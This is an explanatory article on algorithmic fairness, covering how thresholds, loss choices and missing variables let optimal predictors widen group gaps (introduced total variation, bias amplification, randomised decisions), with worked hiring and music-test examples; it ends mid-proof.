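# How training on acceptable labels still produces predictors with unwanted properties

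## Labels, predictors and causal graphs

In supervised learning, a program learns from examples that come with answers. Each example pairs features, the variables the program receives as input, with a label, the target it has to reproduce. A bank can train a predictor on past loan records, an employer on past hiring test results, and an AI company on people's choices between two chatbot answers. By convention, Y stands for the label and Ŷ ("Y-hat") for the prediction, which is the trained program's output. A stands for the protected variable, such as sex or race, whose influence on the prediction is in question.

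When a predictor treats groups unequally, the cause is often that its labels record biased past decisions. But a predictor can also acquire unwanted properties from labels that nobody objects to. *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (Ashurst, Carey and colleagues, 2022) presents a theory of how this happens. If a predictor is perfectly accurate, so that Ŷ equals Y in every case, then any gap between groups in the predictions is the same as the gap in the labels, and so is every other measurable property. A predictor can therefore add an unwanted property only by predicting imperfectly. The theory has to explain why imperfect prediction can favour one group instead of only making predictions less precise, even when the predictor is the best that the available features allow.

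"Perfectly accurate" has to mean accurate in every case where people use the predictor, since a program can match all its training labels and still go wrong on cases missing from the training data. Even a perfectly accurate predictor can be unfair. Chiappa and Isaac (2019), in *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness*, point out that a perfect model automatically passes several common fairness tests, including equal error rates across groups, while fully reproducing any unfair influence in the labels.

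### Three senses of "acceptable labels"

Calling a set of labels acceptable may mean that the labels show no gap between groups. Ashurst and colleagues give the example of a music course that ends with a test, where the label records whether a student passes. Equal numbers of women and men take the course, and half of each sex has high musical aptitude. Regardless of sex, 95% of students with high aptitude pass, as do 5% of those with low aptitude. Half of the women and half of the men therefore pass, so the labels show no gap. This is fairly weak assurance, though, because opposite influences can cancel. For example, examiners might mark women down by exactly as much as the women outperform the men.

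Alternatively, the labels may differ between groups, but only for reasons that those judging the system accept. Suppose that reviewers score job applicants partly on coding experience, which the job requires and more of the men have. The scores then differ by sex, yet many people would call every causal path from sex to the score fair. This is a moral judgement about causes, and reasonable people can disagree. Chiappa and Isaac discuss a college where women more often apply to certain departments, so that sex influences admission through the choice of department. One could call that path fair if the question is what the college is responsible for, and unfair if social discouragement shaped the women's choices. The path would be plainly unfair if the college lowered admission rates in departments because women favoured them. The same admissions records could fit all three accounts. A forbidden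 pathway is a causal path into the prediction that those judging the system do not accept.

In the remaining sense, labels are acceptable if each one is correct for its own case. For example, a bank's records of which borrowers defaulted on their loans may contain no errors. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) uses this case to show that a forbidden pathway can still affect correct labels. If prejudiced employers turn away qualified applicants from one group, members of that group will be out of work more often and will therefore default more often.

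Whether a label is correct also depends on what it is supposed to record. An accurate arrest record can still be misleading about crime, since a person who was never arrested may have committed a crime without being caught. Chiappa and Isaac raise this problem about COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool that courts in Broward County, Florida, used before trial. In the data behind the dispute over the tool, the recorded reoffending rate was 52% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. They argue that these rates do not reflect the true ones because police patrols concentrate on a few neighbourhoods, often poor and non-white ones.

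### Causal models and what they assume

A structural causal model makes the notion of a "path into the labels" precise. It consists of a set of variables, a function for each variable that computes its value from some of the others and a noise term, and a probability distribution over the noise terms, which are independent of one another. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, illustrate this with a lecturer who may put a lecture online. Write L for whether the lecture is online, N for attendance and T for the students' test results:

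L = f₁(ε₁)

N = f₂(L, ε₂)

T = f₃(L, N, ε₃)

The noise terms ε stand for everything the model leaves out, such as student illness. Drawing values for the noise and working through the equations in order simulates one class, and repeating this many times gives the joint distribution of the three variables. The model's graph has an arrow into each variable from every other variable in its equation, so the arrows here are L → N, L → T and N → T. The arrows must not form a loop. Leaving out an arrow is also an assumption. Deleting L → T, for instance, would mean that an online lecture can affect results only by changing who turns up.

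These equations let us distinguish observation from intervention. Observing a variable at some value means selecting the cases that have that value. Intervening means replacing the variable's function with a constant, which cuts all the arrows into that variable and leaves the other functions unchanged. The standard notation is do(X = x). In Chiappa and Isaac's example, observation and intervention differ because age influences both exercise and heart health.

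Some made-up numbers bring out the size of the problem. Let half the population be young and half old. Of the young, 80% exercise and 90% have healthy hearts; of the old, 20% exercise and 50% have healthy hearts; and let exercise have no effect whatever. Among people who exercise, the share with healthy hearts is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%. Among those who do not, it is 58%. Now intervene, and make everybody exercise. The share is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%, and it is also 70% if nobody exercises. The observed difference of 24 percentage points comes entirely from age. The calculation is an instance of a general formula, which is valid here because age accounts for all the non-causal association:

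P(healthy | do(exercise)) = Σ P(healthy | exercise, age) × P(age), summed over the ages

In this example, age is a common cause of exercise and heart health, a structure called a fork (exercise ← age → heart health). Exercise and heart health are dependent, but the dependence disappears among people of the same age. The same happens in a chain, for example if sex influences the choice of degree and degree influences a test result (sex → degree → result). Sex and result are then dependent, but among people with the same degree, sex gives no further information about the result.

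A collider, where two arrows meet, has the opposite effect, because selecting on it can create a dependence between two things that have no causal connection. Suppose that two unrelated diseases each affect 10% of people, and that a hospital admits exactly those who have at least one of them. In the whole population, having one disease doesn't change the probability of having the other. Among the patients, however, anyone without the first disease must have the second, while those with the first have only a 10% probability of having the second. A predictor always works with its features known, so the same kind of dependence can arise when a feature is a collider. In the music example, an early test whose results depend on both aptitude and sex is such a collider.

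The rule known as d-separation extends these three cases to paths of any length, along which the arrows may point either way. Let Z be the set of variables whose values are known. Z blocks a path if at least one of two conditions holds:

- the path contains a variable in Z at which the arrows do not collide;
- the path contains a collider that is not in Z and has no descendant in Z, a descendant being any variable that can be reached from it by following arrows forward.

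If Z blocks every path between two variables, they are d-separated given Z, and they are then independent given Z in every model with that graph, whatever the functions and the noise. If some path stays open, they are d-connected and may be dependent. D-connected variables can still be independent if particular numbers in the model cancel, but Ashurst and colleagues note that they are almost always dependent when the distributions are chosen at random. Holding more variables fixed is not always safer, because a variable that closes one path may be a collider on another, and holding it fixed can open that path.

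### The predictor and its loss in the graph

To analyse training, Ashurst and colleagues add the learning system to the graph. The prediction Ŷ is a square node, the symbol for a decision, with incoming arrows from the features. The utility U is an eight-sided node with incoming arrows from Y and Ŷ, and it measures how well Ŷ predicts Y. For squared error, U = −(Y − Ŷ)². A feature can be a cause or an effect of the label. The main difference from an ordinary causal model is that training determines the function for Ŷ, while the functions for the other variables are given.

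A predictor is optimal if no other function of the same features achieves a higher expected utility. This can fall well short of accuracy. For squared error, the expected loss on cases with a given set of features splits into two parts:

E[(Y − Ŷ)² | features] = Var(Y | features) + (E[Y | features] − Ŷ)²

The predictor controls only the second part, which is zero when Ŷ is the average label among cases with those features. If 70% of the applicants with a certain profile pass a test, the optimal prediction for all of them is 0.7, which leaves an average squared error of 0.21 that further training cannot remove. Only more informative features could reduce it. An optimal predictor is therefore imperfect whenever its features leave the label uncertain, and it then relies on whatever those features reveal about the label, including what they reveal through the protected variable.

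Some features add nothing useful to a prediction, and d-separation can identify them from the graph. A feature is requisite if it is d-connected to U given the other features and the prediction. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) applies this test to a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In its hypothetical cohort, race influences which school students attend, the school influences the quality of their education, and education determines their grades. Gender affects none of these. High school is therefore requisite and gender is not, so some optimal predictor ignores gender. Race is not an input, but it can still influence an optimal prediction through the school.

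As Carey and colleagues stress, reasoning about optimal predictors has the advantage of applying to a whole training regime, before anyone has trained or inspected a model. However, real models may not be optimal. If a model has too little training data, or its class of functions is too simple for the task, it can have faults that one would not expect from the graph, or lack faults that one would.

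### Reward models

Developers of language models train a predictor of this kind on human preferences and call it a reward model. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) describes the standard arrangement, in which a person sees a prompt with two responses and chooses one. The choice is the label. The reward model r assigns each response a score. Under the Bradley-Terry model (1952), the probability that the person chooses response y over response y′ is σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged. Training adjusts r to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which for each pair is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) and is large when the model gave the person's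 choice a low probability. *RENEW* (2026), which uses human preferences to repair learned simulators, presents the same formula and loss as the usual method. Developers then train a policy, the language model that writes the responses, to produce responses with a high average score, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), newer recipes also include long stages of training on rewards that a program can verify, as in mathematics, and some combine these with reward models in a final stage.

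### Origins in causal fairness and incentive analysis

The theory joins two lines of research. One began in 2017, when several groups started using causal models to study fairness. Kusner and colleagues called a prediction counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. One of their examples shows how acceptable labels can still produce an unfair predictor. Aggressive drivers tend to prefer red cars and to have more accidents. Members of a certain race also prefer red cars, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer who predicts accidents from the colour of the car alone will therefore overcharge members of that race. Kusner and colleagues wrote that leaving race out of the inputs "may introduce unfairness into an otherwise fair world".

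In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) explained why statistics alone cannot settle whether a predictor discriminates. They gave two causal graphs that can generate identical data, and an optimal predictor that discriminates in one but not the other. No test computed from the data can tell the graphs apart, so the choice between them has to be argued on other grounds. They also defined proxy discrimination, in which a stand-in for the protected variable, such as a person's name, influences the prediction.

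The other line of research comes from decision analysis, where people had long used influence diagrams, graphs with nodes for decisions and utilities, to make better choices. Carey and colleagues, and then Everitt and colleagues, used these diagrams to work out how a system trained to maximise a given objective would behave. They proved that every optimal predictor is counterfactually unfair exactly when the protected variable has a response incentive, meaning that every optimal predictor changes its output in response to some change in that variable. But this result concerns only the prediction, and a predictor may respond to race merely because the label does. Ashurst and colleagues, including Carey, Everitt and Chiappa, therefore compared the prediction with the label. They defined introduced total variation as the size of the group gap in the predictions minus the size of the gap in the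 labels.

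## Measuring the gap a predictor adds, and how thresholds create it

Introduced total variation (ITV) compares two gaps, so it needs a measure of a gap. Ashurst and colleagues use average total variation (ATV), which is the difference between two groups in the average value of a variable V:

ATV(V) = E[V | A = a₁] − E[V | A = a₀]

Here a₀ stands for a baseline group and a₁ for a marginalised group. If V is a test result coded as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, its average is the pass rate, and ATV is the difference in pass rates. ITV is then

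ITV = |ATV(Ŷ)| − |ATV(Y)|

A positive value means the predictor has widened the gap, zero means it has reproduced the gap, and a negative value means it has narrowed the gap. Estimating ITV requires only a sample of cases with labels, predictions and group membership, and no causal graph. However, taking absolute values removes the direction of the gap. If the labels favour men by 10 percentage points and the predictions favour women by 10, ITV is zero. Both ATVs are therefore worth reporting alongside ITV.

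### The hiring test

Ashurst and colleagues illustrate the measure with a model that predicts whether job applicants will pass a hiring test. Its only feature is the applicant's degree, which is in either maths or statistics. Among the men, 80% have maths degrees and 20% have statistics degrees; among the women it is the other way round. Of the mathematicians, 51% pass the test, and of the statisticians, 49%. Sex makes no difference to the result except through the degree. The pass rates are therefore

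men: 0.8 × 51% + 0.2 × 49% = 50.6%

women: 0.2 × 51% + 0.8 × 49% = 49.4%

and the gap in the labels is 0.012.

Suppose the developers train the model with squared error and let it output any number between 0 and 1. The optimal prediction is then 0.51 for a mathematician and 0.49 for a statistician. If they instead use zero-one loss, which counts wrong answers, and require the model to output either 1 or 0, the optimal prediction is the more likely result, so every mathematician gets a 1 and every statistician gets a 0.

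| Loss | Maths | Statistics | Average for men | Average for women | Gap | ITV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.506 | 0.494 | 0.012 | 0 |
| Zero-one | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.588 |

The applicants, labels and feature are the same in both rows. Zero-one loss considers only which side of 50% a probability falls on, so a difference of two percentage points between the degrees becomes a difference of 100. Most of this difference carries over into the gap between the sexes, because they differ so much in their choice of degree. Choosing the highest-scoring of several chatbot answers is similarly all-or-nothing.

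The wider gap comes with hardly any gain in accuracy. If half the applicants are women, the zero-one predictor is right 51% of the time, while a predictor that passed everyone would be right 50% of the time. It is also equally accurate for both sexes, so an audit that compared only accuracy would find nothing wrong. But the kinds of error differ. Among the men, 39.2% fail despite a predicted pass (false positives) and 9.8% pass despite a predicted fail (false negatives). Among the women, these figures are reversed. For yes-or-no labels and predictions, a group's predicted pass rate minus its true pass rate equals its share of false positives minus its share of false negatives. The predictor therefore raises the men's pass rate by 29.4 points and lowers the women's by 29.4, adding 58.8 points to the gap. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) similarly breaks down the added gap in automated scoring of English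 language learners' work. That gap widens when the model gives more undeserved high scores to other students and misses more of the high scores that the learners deserve.

A threshold can also narrow a gap. If 70% of mathematicians and 60% of statisticians passed, the label gap would be 0.06, but a zero-one predictor would predict that everyone passes, so its gap would be zero. How much a threshold widens or narrows a gap depends on how many members of each group fall on either side of the threshold. In a simulation, Ashurst and colleagues drew 1,000 random models with six variables, all with causal graphs that permit an added gap. Under zero-one loss, 20% had an ITV above 0.01. This suggests that the effect can arise without carefully chosen numbers, although random models are not a sample of real prediction tasks.

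Squared error avoids the problem in the hiring test because it is a P-admissible loss, meaning that the best prediction is the expected label given the features. Cross-entropy is also P-admissible. But using such a loss helps only if people use the score directly. If an employer trains with squared error and then rejects everyone below 0.5, the ITV is again 0.588. Where the output is naturally a quantity, such as an insurance payment, nobody needs to apply a threshold. Even then, a P-admissible loss can leave an added gap if the predictor lacks a variable needed to interpret its features.

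### Separation and sufficiency

Researchers already had two criteria for comparing predictions with labels. Separation requires Ŷ to be independent of A given Y, so people with the same true result have the same distribution of predictions, whatever their group. For yes-or-no predictions, this means that error rates are equal across groups, both among people who pass and among people who fail. Sufficiency requires Y to be independent of A given Ŷ, so people with the same prediction have the same chance of each true result, whatever their group. Sufficiency is closely related to calibration within each group.

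Ashurst and colleagues prove that separation rules out a positive ITV if the label is 0 or 1 and the prediction lies between 0 and 1. Write e₁ for the average prediction among people whose label is 1, and e₀ for the average among people whose label is 0. Under separation these averages are the same in both groups, which gives

ATV(Ŷ) = ATV(Y) × (e₁ − e₀)

The factor in brackets cannot be larger than 1 in size, so the gap cannot grow. Exchanging Y and Ŷ gives the result for sufficiency. If the prediction is 0 or 1 and the label lies between 0 and 1, then

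ATV(Y) = ATV(Ŷ) × (r₁ − r₀)

where r₁ and r₀ are the average labels among people with predictions of 1 and 0. The gap in the predictions is then at least as large as the gap in the labels, and ITV cannot be negative.

The zero-one predictor in the hiring test satisfies sufficiency, because once we know an applicant's degree, knowing their sex doesn't help predict the result. Yet it turns a gap of 0.6 × (0.51 − 0.49) = 0.012 in pass rates into a gap of 0.6 in predictions, which is fifty times as large. The predictor fails separation, which would have prevented the added gap. But separation isn't necessary for that, since the squared-error predictor also fails it and adds no gap. Among the applicants who pass, about 81% of the men and 21% of the women have maths degrees, so the squared-error predictor gives the men higher scores on average.

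The conditions on the values matter too. Suppose the label were a mark, 0.51 for every mathematician and 0.49 for every statistician, and a predictor turned these marks into 1 and 0. Separation would hold because the prediction would depend only on the label, yet the gap would grow from 0.012 to 0.6. With the original pass-or-fail labels, a predictor that output 0.501 for mathematicians and 0.499 for statisticians would satisfy sufficiency but shrink the gap to a tenth of its size.

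Mutual information gives a version of these results that does not need such conditions. I(X; Y) measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y, and it is zero only if the two are independent. I(X; Y | Z) is the same quantity when Z is already known. Ashurst and colleagues define introduced mutual information as I(Ŷ; A) − I(Y; A). The separation gap, I(Ŷ; A | Y), measures how far a predictor is from satisfying separation, and the sufficiency gap, I(Y; A | Ŷ), does the same for sufficiency.

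To connect these quantities, consider how much the label and the prediction together reveal about a person's group. We can count the label's contribution first, or the prediction's:

I(A; Y, Ŷ) = I(Y; A) + I(Ŷ; A | Y)

I(A; Y, Ŷ) = I(Ŷ; A) + I(Y; A | Ŷ)

Both lines have the same total, so

I(Ŷ; A) − I(Y; A) = I(Ŷ; A | Y) − I(Y; A | Ŷ)

Introduced mutual information equals the separation gap minus the sufficiency gap. Neither gap can be negative, so a small separation gap limits how much dependence on the group a predictor can add, and a small sufficiency gap limits how much it can remove. The identity also implies that I(Ŷ; A) and the sufficiency gap add up to at least I(Y; A), so if the labels depend strongly on the group, no predictor can be both nearly independent of the group and close to satisfying sufficiency.

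Mutual information measures dependence, though, not how far apart the predictions are. With equal numbers of men and women, both predictors in the hiring test have an introduced mutual information of about 0.28 bits, because scores of 0.51 and 0.49 reveal an applicant's degree as reliably as 1 and 0 do. Only ITV distinguishes the predictor that rejects every statistician from the one that scores them slightly lower.

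### Splitting the gap by causal path

ITV is a single number for the whole gap. Plecko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, divide the gap in thresholded decisions into an inherited part and an added part, and they do this for each type of causal path. Let S be a person's score, meaning the estimated probability of a positive label, and t the threshold. The margin complement is what the threshold adds to the score:

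M = 1(S ≥ t) − S

The term 1(S ≥ t) equals 1 if the score reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. In the hiring test, with a threshold of 0.5, M is 0.49 for a mathematician and −0.49 for a statistician. Every decision is the sum of S and M, so every difference in average decisions is the difference in average S plus the difference in average M. In the hiring test, this is 0.6 = 0.012 + 0.588.

The gap along each type of path is also the sum of contributions from S and M. A direct effect runs straight from the protected variable to the decision. An indirect effect runs through mediators, which are variables that the protected variable influences, such as the degree. A spurious effect comes from confounders, which are associated with the protected variable but not caused by it. Plecko and Bareinboim show that the total gap is the sum of the contributions of S and M along all three. They also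 show that, under certain assumptions, along each type of path S contributes the same amount as the true label does, so S's contribution is inherited from the world and M's comes from the threshold.

A made-up example, loosely based on one of theirs, shows why the paths matter. Of the applicants to a company, 50% of the women and 70% of the men have a doctorate. In the past, the company hired 10% of women without a doctorate. A doctorate raised an applicant's chances by 50 percentage points and being a man raised them by 10, so the company hired 35% of the women and 55% of the men. Half of this 20-point gap is direct and half runs through the doctorate. Now the company predicts these decisions and hires everyone with a score of at least 50%. Women score 10% without a doctorate and 60% with one, and men score 20% without and 70% with, so the company hires exactly the applicants with doctorates.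 The gap is still 20 points and ITV is zero, but the threshold has replaced the 10 points of direct effect with 10 more points of indirect effect through the doctorate. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether one accepts the doctorate as a criterion.

The claim that S's part is inherited depends on several assumptions. The protected variable has two values, and the other features divide into confounders and mediators. The score must be optimal under squared error, with the protected variable among its inputs. Finally, no hidden common causes connect the variables, except that the protected variable and the confounders may be associated. An unrecorded influence on both education and hiring would violate this last assumption. Plecko and Bareinboim acknowledge the limitation and suggest computing bounds on the effects where the assumptions are in doubt.

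They apply the method to three real datasets and imagine a decision for each. The MIMIC-IV dataset comes from intensive care at a Boston hospital. The decision is to keep half of the patients in the most acute unit, choosing those with the highest predicted risk of dying in hospital or staying more than ten days. The direct effect of race made black patients less likely to get this care than white patients, and the threshold added to the disadvantage. The indirect and spurious effects made black patients more likely to get it, and the threshold added to these as well. In US census data from 2018, the decision is to give a bonus to employees whose predicted probability of earning more than $50,000 exceeds 50%. The direct and indirect effects of sex both favoured men. The threshold added to the direct effect, but its contribution to the indirect effect was not statistically significant.

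The remaining dataset concerns COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool used in Broward County. In the records, race had no significant direct effect on whether people reoffended, but it did have one on the COMPAS score. This disparity arose before anyone applied a threshold, which is possible because a commercial score need not be optimal. Thresholding at 50% then contributed to all three types of effect. In both the COMPAS and the hospital data, a small minority of people accounted for much of the direct effect, which makes sense because a small direct effect on the score can change a decision only for people close to the threshold.

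Under US anti-discrimination law, an employer may sometimes use a criterion that disadvantages one group if the business needs it. Suppose a court accepts the applicant's degree as such a criterion. The ruling could allow the employer only to pass on the existing 1.2-point gap, or also to turn it into a 60-point gap. Plecko and Bareinboim propose a separate standard for each case. Under weak business necessity, the effect on the score along an accepted path must equal the effect on the label, and the threshold must contribute nothing. Strong business necessity has the same requirement for the score but does not restrict the threshold's contribution. Along a path the court does not accept, the effect on the score and the threshold's contribution must both be zero.

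The weak standard is demanding because a threshold must not narrow a gap or widen it. In the hiring test, no fixed rule based on the degree can meet it. The employer could accept everyone, no one, only mathematicians or only statisticians, and these rules give a gap of 0 or 0.6, never the required 0.012. To meet the standard, the employer would have to use more information or leave some decisions to chance.

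### Bias amplification in trained models

Researchers found added gaps in image models before anyone had a general theory of them. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) trained a model to identify the activity in a photograph and who was doing it. Men were 33% of the cooks in the training images but only 16% in the model's predictions. Across all activities, the share of the more common sex rose by an average of 5 percentage points, and by 7.2 points where that sex made up over 70%. One would expect this from a threshold, because the model outputs only the most probable description of each image, so a moderate lean towards one sex can decide the answer every time.

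To reduce the amplification, Zhao and colleagues adjusted the predictions for the whole test set together, so that the sex ratio for each activity stayed close to the ratio in training. On another dataset, MS-COCO, where the task was to recognise objects, this reduced the average amplification from 0.040 to 0.021 with almost no loss of accuracy. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, corrected the same predictions more simply. The model identified a man in 75.6% of the images, although men appeared in only 71.2%, so they moved the decision threshold until the rates matched. The measured amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001 without retraining.

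Part of this result may reflect flaws in the measure, which Wang and Russakovsky also criticised. Men appeared in about 71% of all the images but only 56% of those with ovens, so ovens were associated with women. The 2017 measure treated ovens as associated with men because more than half of the images with ovens showed a man. When the model exaggerated the association with women, the measure therefore registered a reduction in bias. The measure also did not distinguish between two kinds of error. Among images in which the model identified a keyboard, the share with men rose from 70% to 83%. This happened because the model identified too many people with keyboards as men, but it could be misread as the model predicting too many keyboards in images of men, where it actually predicted too few. Wang and Russakovsky's own measure therefore separates the influence of a person's group on the predicted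 task from the influence of the task on the predicted group.

Their directional measure has a flaw of its own, as it misses amplification when the data are perfectly balanced. *DPA* (2024) tests it on a version of the COMPAS data with 874 people in each combination of group and outcome. A model's predictions divided one group 1,145 to 603 between the two outcomes and the other 948 to 800, yet the measure reported zero amplification. ITV would detect the change because the label gap is zero while the predicted rates differ by at least 11 percentage points, whichever outcome each count refers to.

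The choice of measure also affects conclusions about COMPAS. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) reports that logistic regression, a simple, common type of model, amplified the racial disparity in the COMPAS data by 20.58%, measured by the ratio between the groups' rates. It infers that COMPAS itself probably amplifies the disparity by at least as much, since such models are more accurate than COMPAS. That inference is doubtful, because accuracy alone does not determine how errors divide between groups. Wang and Russakovsky applied their own measure, which uses differences instead of ratios, to COMPAS's actual predictions and found amplification close to zero at almost every threshold. They also found large differences in false positive rates at all realistic thresholds, and warned against treating a lack of amplification as proof of fairness.

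Amplification can arise from stopping training too early as well as from thresholds, as Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) show in *When majority rules, minority loses*. They write the total loss as the sum of a majority part and a minority part. If the minority is small and its data vary little, its part hardly affects the gradient, which is the direction in which training adjusts the model. Almost any step that reduces the total loss then also reduces the majority's loss, and training can first arrive at a "stereotypical" predictor that fits only the majority. Bachoc and colleagues prove that a predictor fitting all the data lies close by, but this closeness makes the gradients between the two tiny, so training can take a long time to get from one to the other.

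One test of this used census data in which women with high incomes made up 3% of the training set. The model needed about five times as many passes through the data to reach 90% training accuracy on these women as to reach 90% overall. If training stopped at the earlier point, the model would still misclassify many of these women as low earners. In image experiments where one of ten classes kept only 1% of its images, the extra training needed ranged from 145% to 450%, and the largest networks needed the least. A different threshold might close the average gap in such a case, but it could not supply what the model failed to learn about the minority.

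Balancing the groups in the training data is not always enough either. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) describes a model that outlines structures in medical images. Its training data were balanced by age, but the labels were less accurate for some ages than for others, and the model amplified this bias. The study also found that testing a model against biased labels misrepresents its disparities. This caution also applies to ITV, because its baseline is the gap in the recorded labels.

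*Position* (2026), a paper on how training shapes models, reports that no existing method reliably produces a chosen rate, such as a given share of women in an occupation, and that setting the training data to that rate is not enough. It also cites Hall and colleagues (2022), who found that amplification occurs mainly when a model can recognise a person's group more easily than the class it must predict, and that it increases with overconfidence. This last finding fits the analysis of thresholds, since overconfident scores are already close to the 0 or 1 that a threshold produces.

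Image generators have no threshold, but a choice made after training can have a similar effect. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) studies diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image step by step. Changing the settings of this process increased or reduced amplification without any change to the trained model.

### Leaving decisions to chance

An employer who must give a yes-or-no answer can avoid widening the gap by accepting each applicant with a probability equal to their score. In the hiring test, the employer would accept 51% of mathematicians and 49% of statisticians at random. As Ashurst and colleagues note, this keeps ITV at zero on average over many draws.

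Randomising lowers accuracy somewhat. For a score p above one half, a fixed decision is right with probability p, while a random decision that is positive with probability p is right with probability p² + (1 − p)². Accuracy falls from 51% to 50.02% at p = 0.51, and from 75% to 62.5% at p = 0.75. Randomising therefore loses little accuracy close to the threshold, which is also where a fixed rule treats nearly identical people most differently.

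Menghani, McFowland and Neill (2023), in *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact*, consider randomizing the threshold, a more limited use of chance. In their example, every defendant in one group has a 51% probability of reoffending and every defendant in another has a 49% probability. A fixed threshold of 50% labels everyone in the first group high-risk and nobody in the second, so the false positive rates are 100% and 0%, even though every score is correct. If each defendant's threshold is instead drawn at random between 40% and 60%, the rates become 55% and 45%. If it is drawn between 0% and 100%, they become 51% and 49%.

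Menghani and colleagues themselves consider adding such randomness undesirable because it increases the differences between individuals, so that two defendants with identical records could receive different treatment. They also point out that courts already have some randomness, since defendants get a harsh or a lenient judge by chance. An alternative is to use different thresholds for different groups. On the COMPAS data, a common threshold of 45% gave false positive rates of 44.8% for black defendants and 22.0% for others. Using thresholds of 50% for black defendants and 40% for others brought these rates to 34.3% and 32.5%, but it meant explicitly treating people differently by race.

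How serious the objection is depends on what people are competing for. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, defend lotteries for goods such as jobs and organs. They draw on the philosopher John Broome, who argued that when several people have a claim to something only one can have, fairness requires giving each a chance in proportion to the strength of their claim. If one patient has a 51% chance of surviving with a new kidney and another has 49%, always choosing the first gives the second no chance at all, despite an almost equal claim. Jain, Creel and Wilson exclude criminal justice because a court should judge each defendant without comparing them with others, so on their view randomization is a poor remedy in the reoffending example.

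Brad Hooker, another philosopher, objected that a weighted lottery could be very unfair when claims differ greatly. Jain and colleagues adapt the objection to a patient with a 99% chance of survival who loses the kidney to one with a 1% chance. In response, they propose a partial lottery, which gives some places to the strongest candidates and draws lots for the rest among people near the cut-off. They tested this on Swiss data about unemployed people, using a support programme with places for a quarter of them, meant for those who would otherwise stay unemployed for at least a year. Allocating half the places by lottery reduced the programme's success in reaching that group by only 0.8%.

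Lotteries may also help people whom every institution would otherwise reject. If many employers use similar models with fixed thresholds, they can all reject the same applicants. In one of Jain and colleagues' simulations with more than two decision-makers, giving up 2% of expected benefit reduced the share of people rejected by all of them by more than 20%.

Some research funders use a partial lottery, accepting the best proposals, rejecting the worst and giving those in the middle equal chances. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) points out that a tiny change in score can still move a proposal from certain acceptance into the lottery, or from the lottery to rejection. It proposes a rule under which the chance of selection changes smoothly with the score. Menghani and colleagues' random thresholds have a similar effect. With thresholds between 40% and 60%,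 each additional point of risk raises the probability of a high-risk label by five points, so a two-point gap between groups can grow to at most ten points.

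## How a missing variable creates a gap the labels lack

An optimal predictor can add a gap between groups even under squared error, which does not enlarge small differences as a threshold does. This happens when a feature means different things for different groups and the predictor lacks the information to tell the groups apart. Ashurst and colleagues illustrate the problem with the music course, an example adapted from Chiappa and Isaac, and then work out which causal graphs allow it.

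### The music test

In the music course, half of each sex has high aptitude, and 95% of high-aptitude students and 5% of low-aptitude students pass the final test. Suppose students also take an initial test that is biased against women. All high-aptitude men pass it, but only 90% of high-aptitude women do. Among low-aptitude students, 5% of each sex pass. A model then predicts the final result from the initial result alone.

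With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the initial test divides the students as follows:

| | Pass, high aptitude | Pass, low aptitude | Fail, high aptitude | Fail, low aptitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 500 | 25 | 0 | 475 |
| Women | 450 | 25 | 50 | 475 |

Of the 1,000 students who pass, 950 have high aptitude, so their chance of passing the final test is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. Of the 1,000 who fail, only 50 have high aptitude, and the chance is 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095. Under squared error these two numbers are the optimal predictions. The averages for each sex are

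men: 0.525 × 0.905 + 0.475 × 0.095 = 0.52025

women: 0.475 × 0.905 + 0.525 × 0.095 = 0.47975

The predictions therefore favour men by 0.0405. Since men and women pass the final test at the same rate, the label gap is zero and the whole 0.0405 is ITV. Under zero-one loss, the model predicts a pass for everyone who passed the initial test, and ITV is 0.525 − 0.475 = 0.05.

The problem arises mostly among the students who fail the initial test. Among them, 50 of the 525 women have high aptitude and none of the 475 men do, but a model without sex as an input has to give them all the same score. In the graph sex → initial test ← aptitude → final test, the initial test is a collider, so sex helps predict the final result only when the initial result is known. The same structure applies to the insurer who predicts accidents from the colour of a car, with race in place of sex and aggressive driving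 in place of aptitude.

### Requisite features

Whether a graph allows an added gap depends on its requisite features, which are the features that stay d-connected to the utility U given the prediction Ŷ and all the other features. Every feature W has a trivial route to the utility through the prediction (W → Ŷ → U). The definition holds Ŷ fixed to block this route, so any remaining connection runs through the label, and only such a connection can make a feature informative.

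Whether a feature is requisite depends on the other features. In the hiring test, the degree is requisite because it influences the result. If the employer also records membership of the maths society, and membership depends only on the degree, then membership correlates with the test result but is not requisite, because it adds no information once the degree is known. Conversely, in the music example, sex is independent of the final result, yet it would be requisite if the model received it along with the initial result.

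A lemma from earlier work on influence diagrams guarantees that some optimal predictor uses only the requisite features. The lemma holds for every model with the given graph and for every loss.

### The criterion for any loss

Ashurst and colleagues say that a model gives an incentive for an added gap if every optimal predictor in it has a positive ITV. They prove (Theorem 11) that a graph is compatible with such a model if and only if at least one requisite feature is d-connected to the protected variable A without conditioning on any other variables.

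The "only if" direction has a short proof. Suppose that no requisite feature is d-connected to A. Let R be the set of requisite features, and choose an optimal predictor that uses only R. For any group a,

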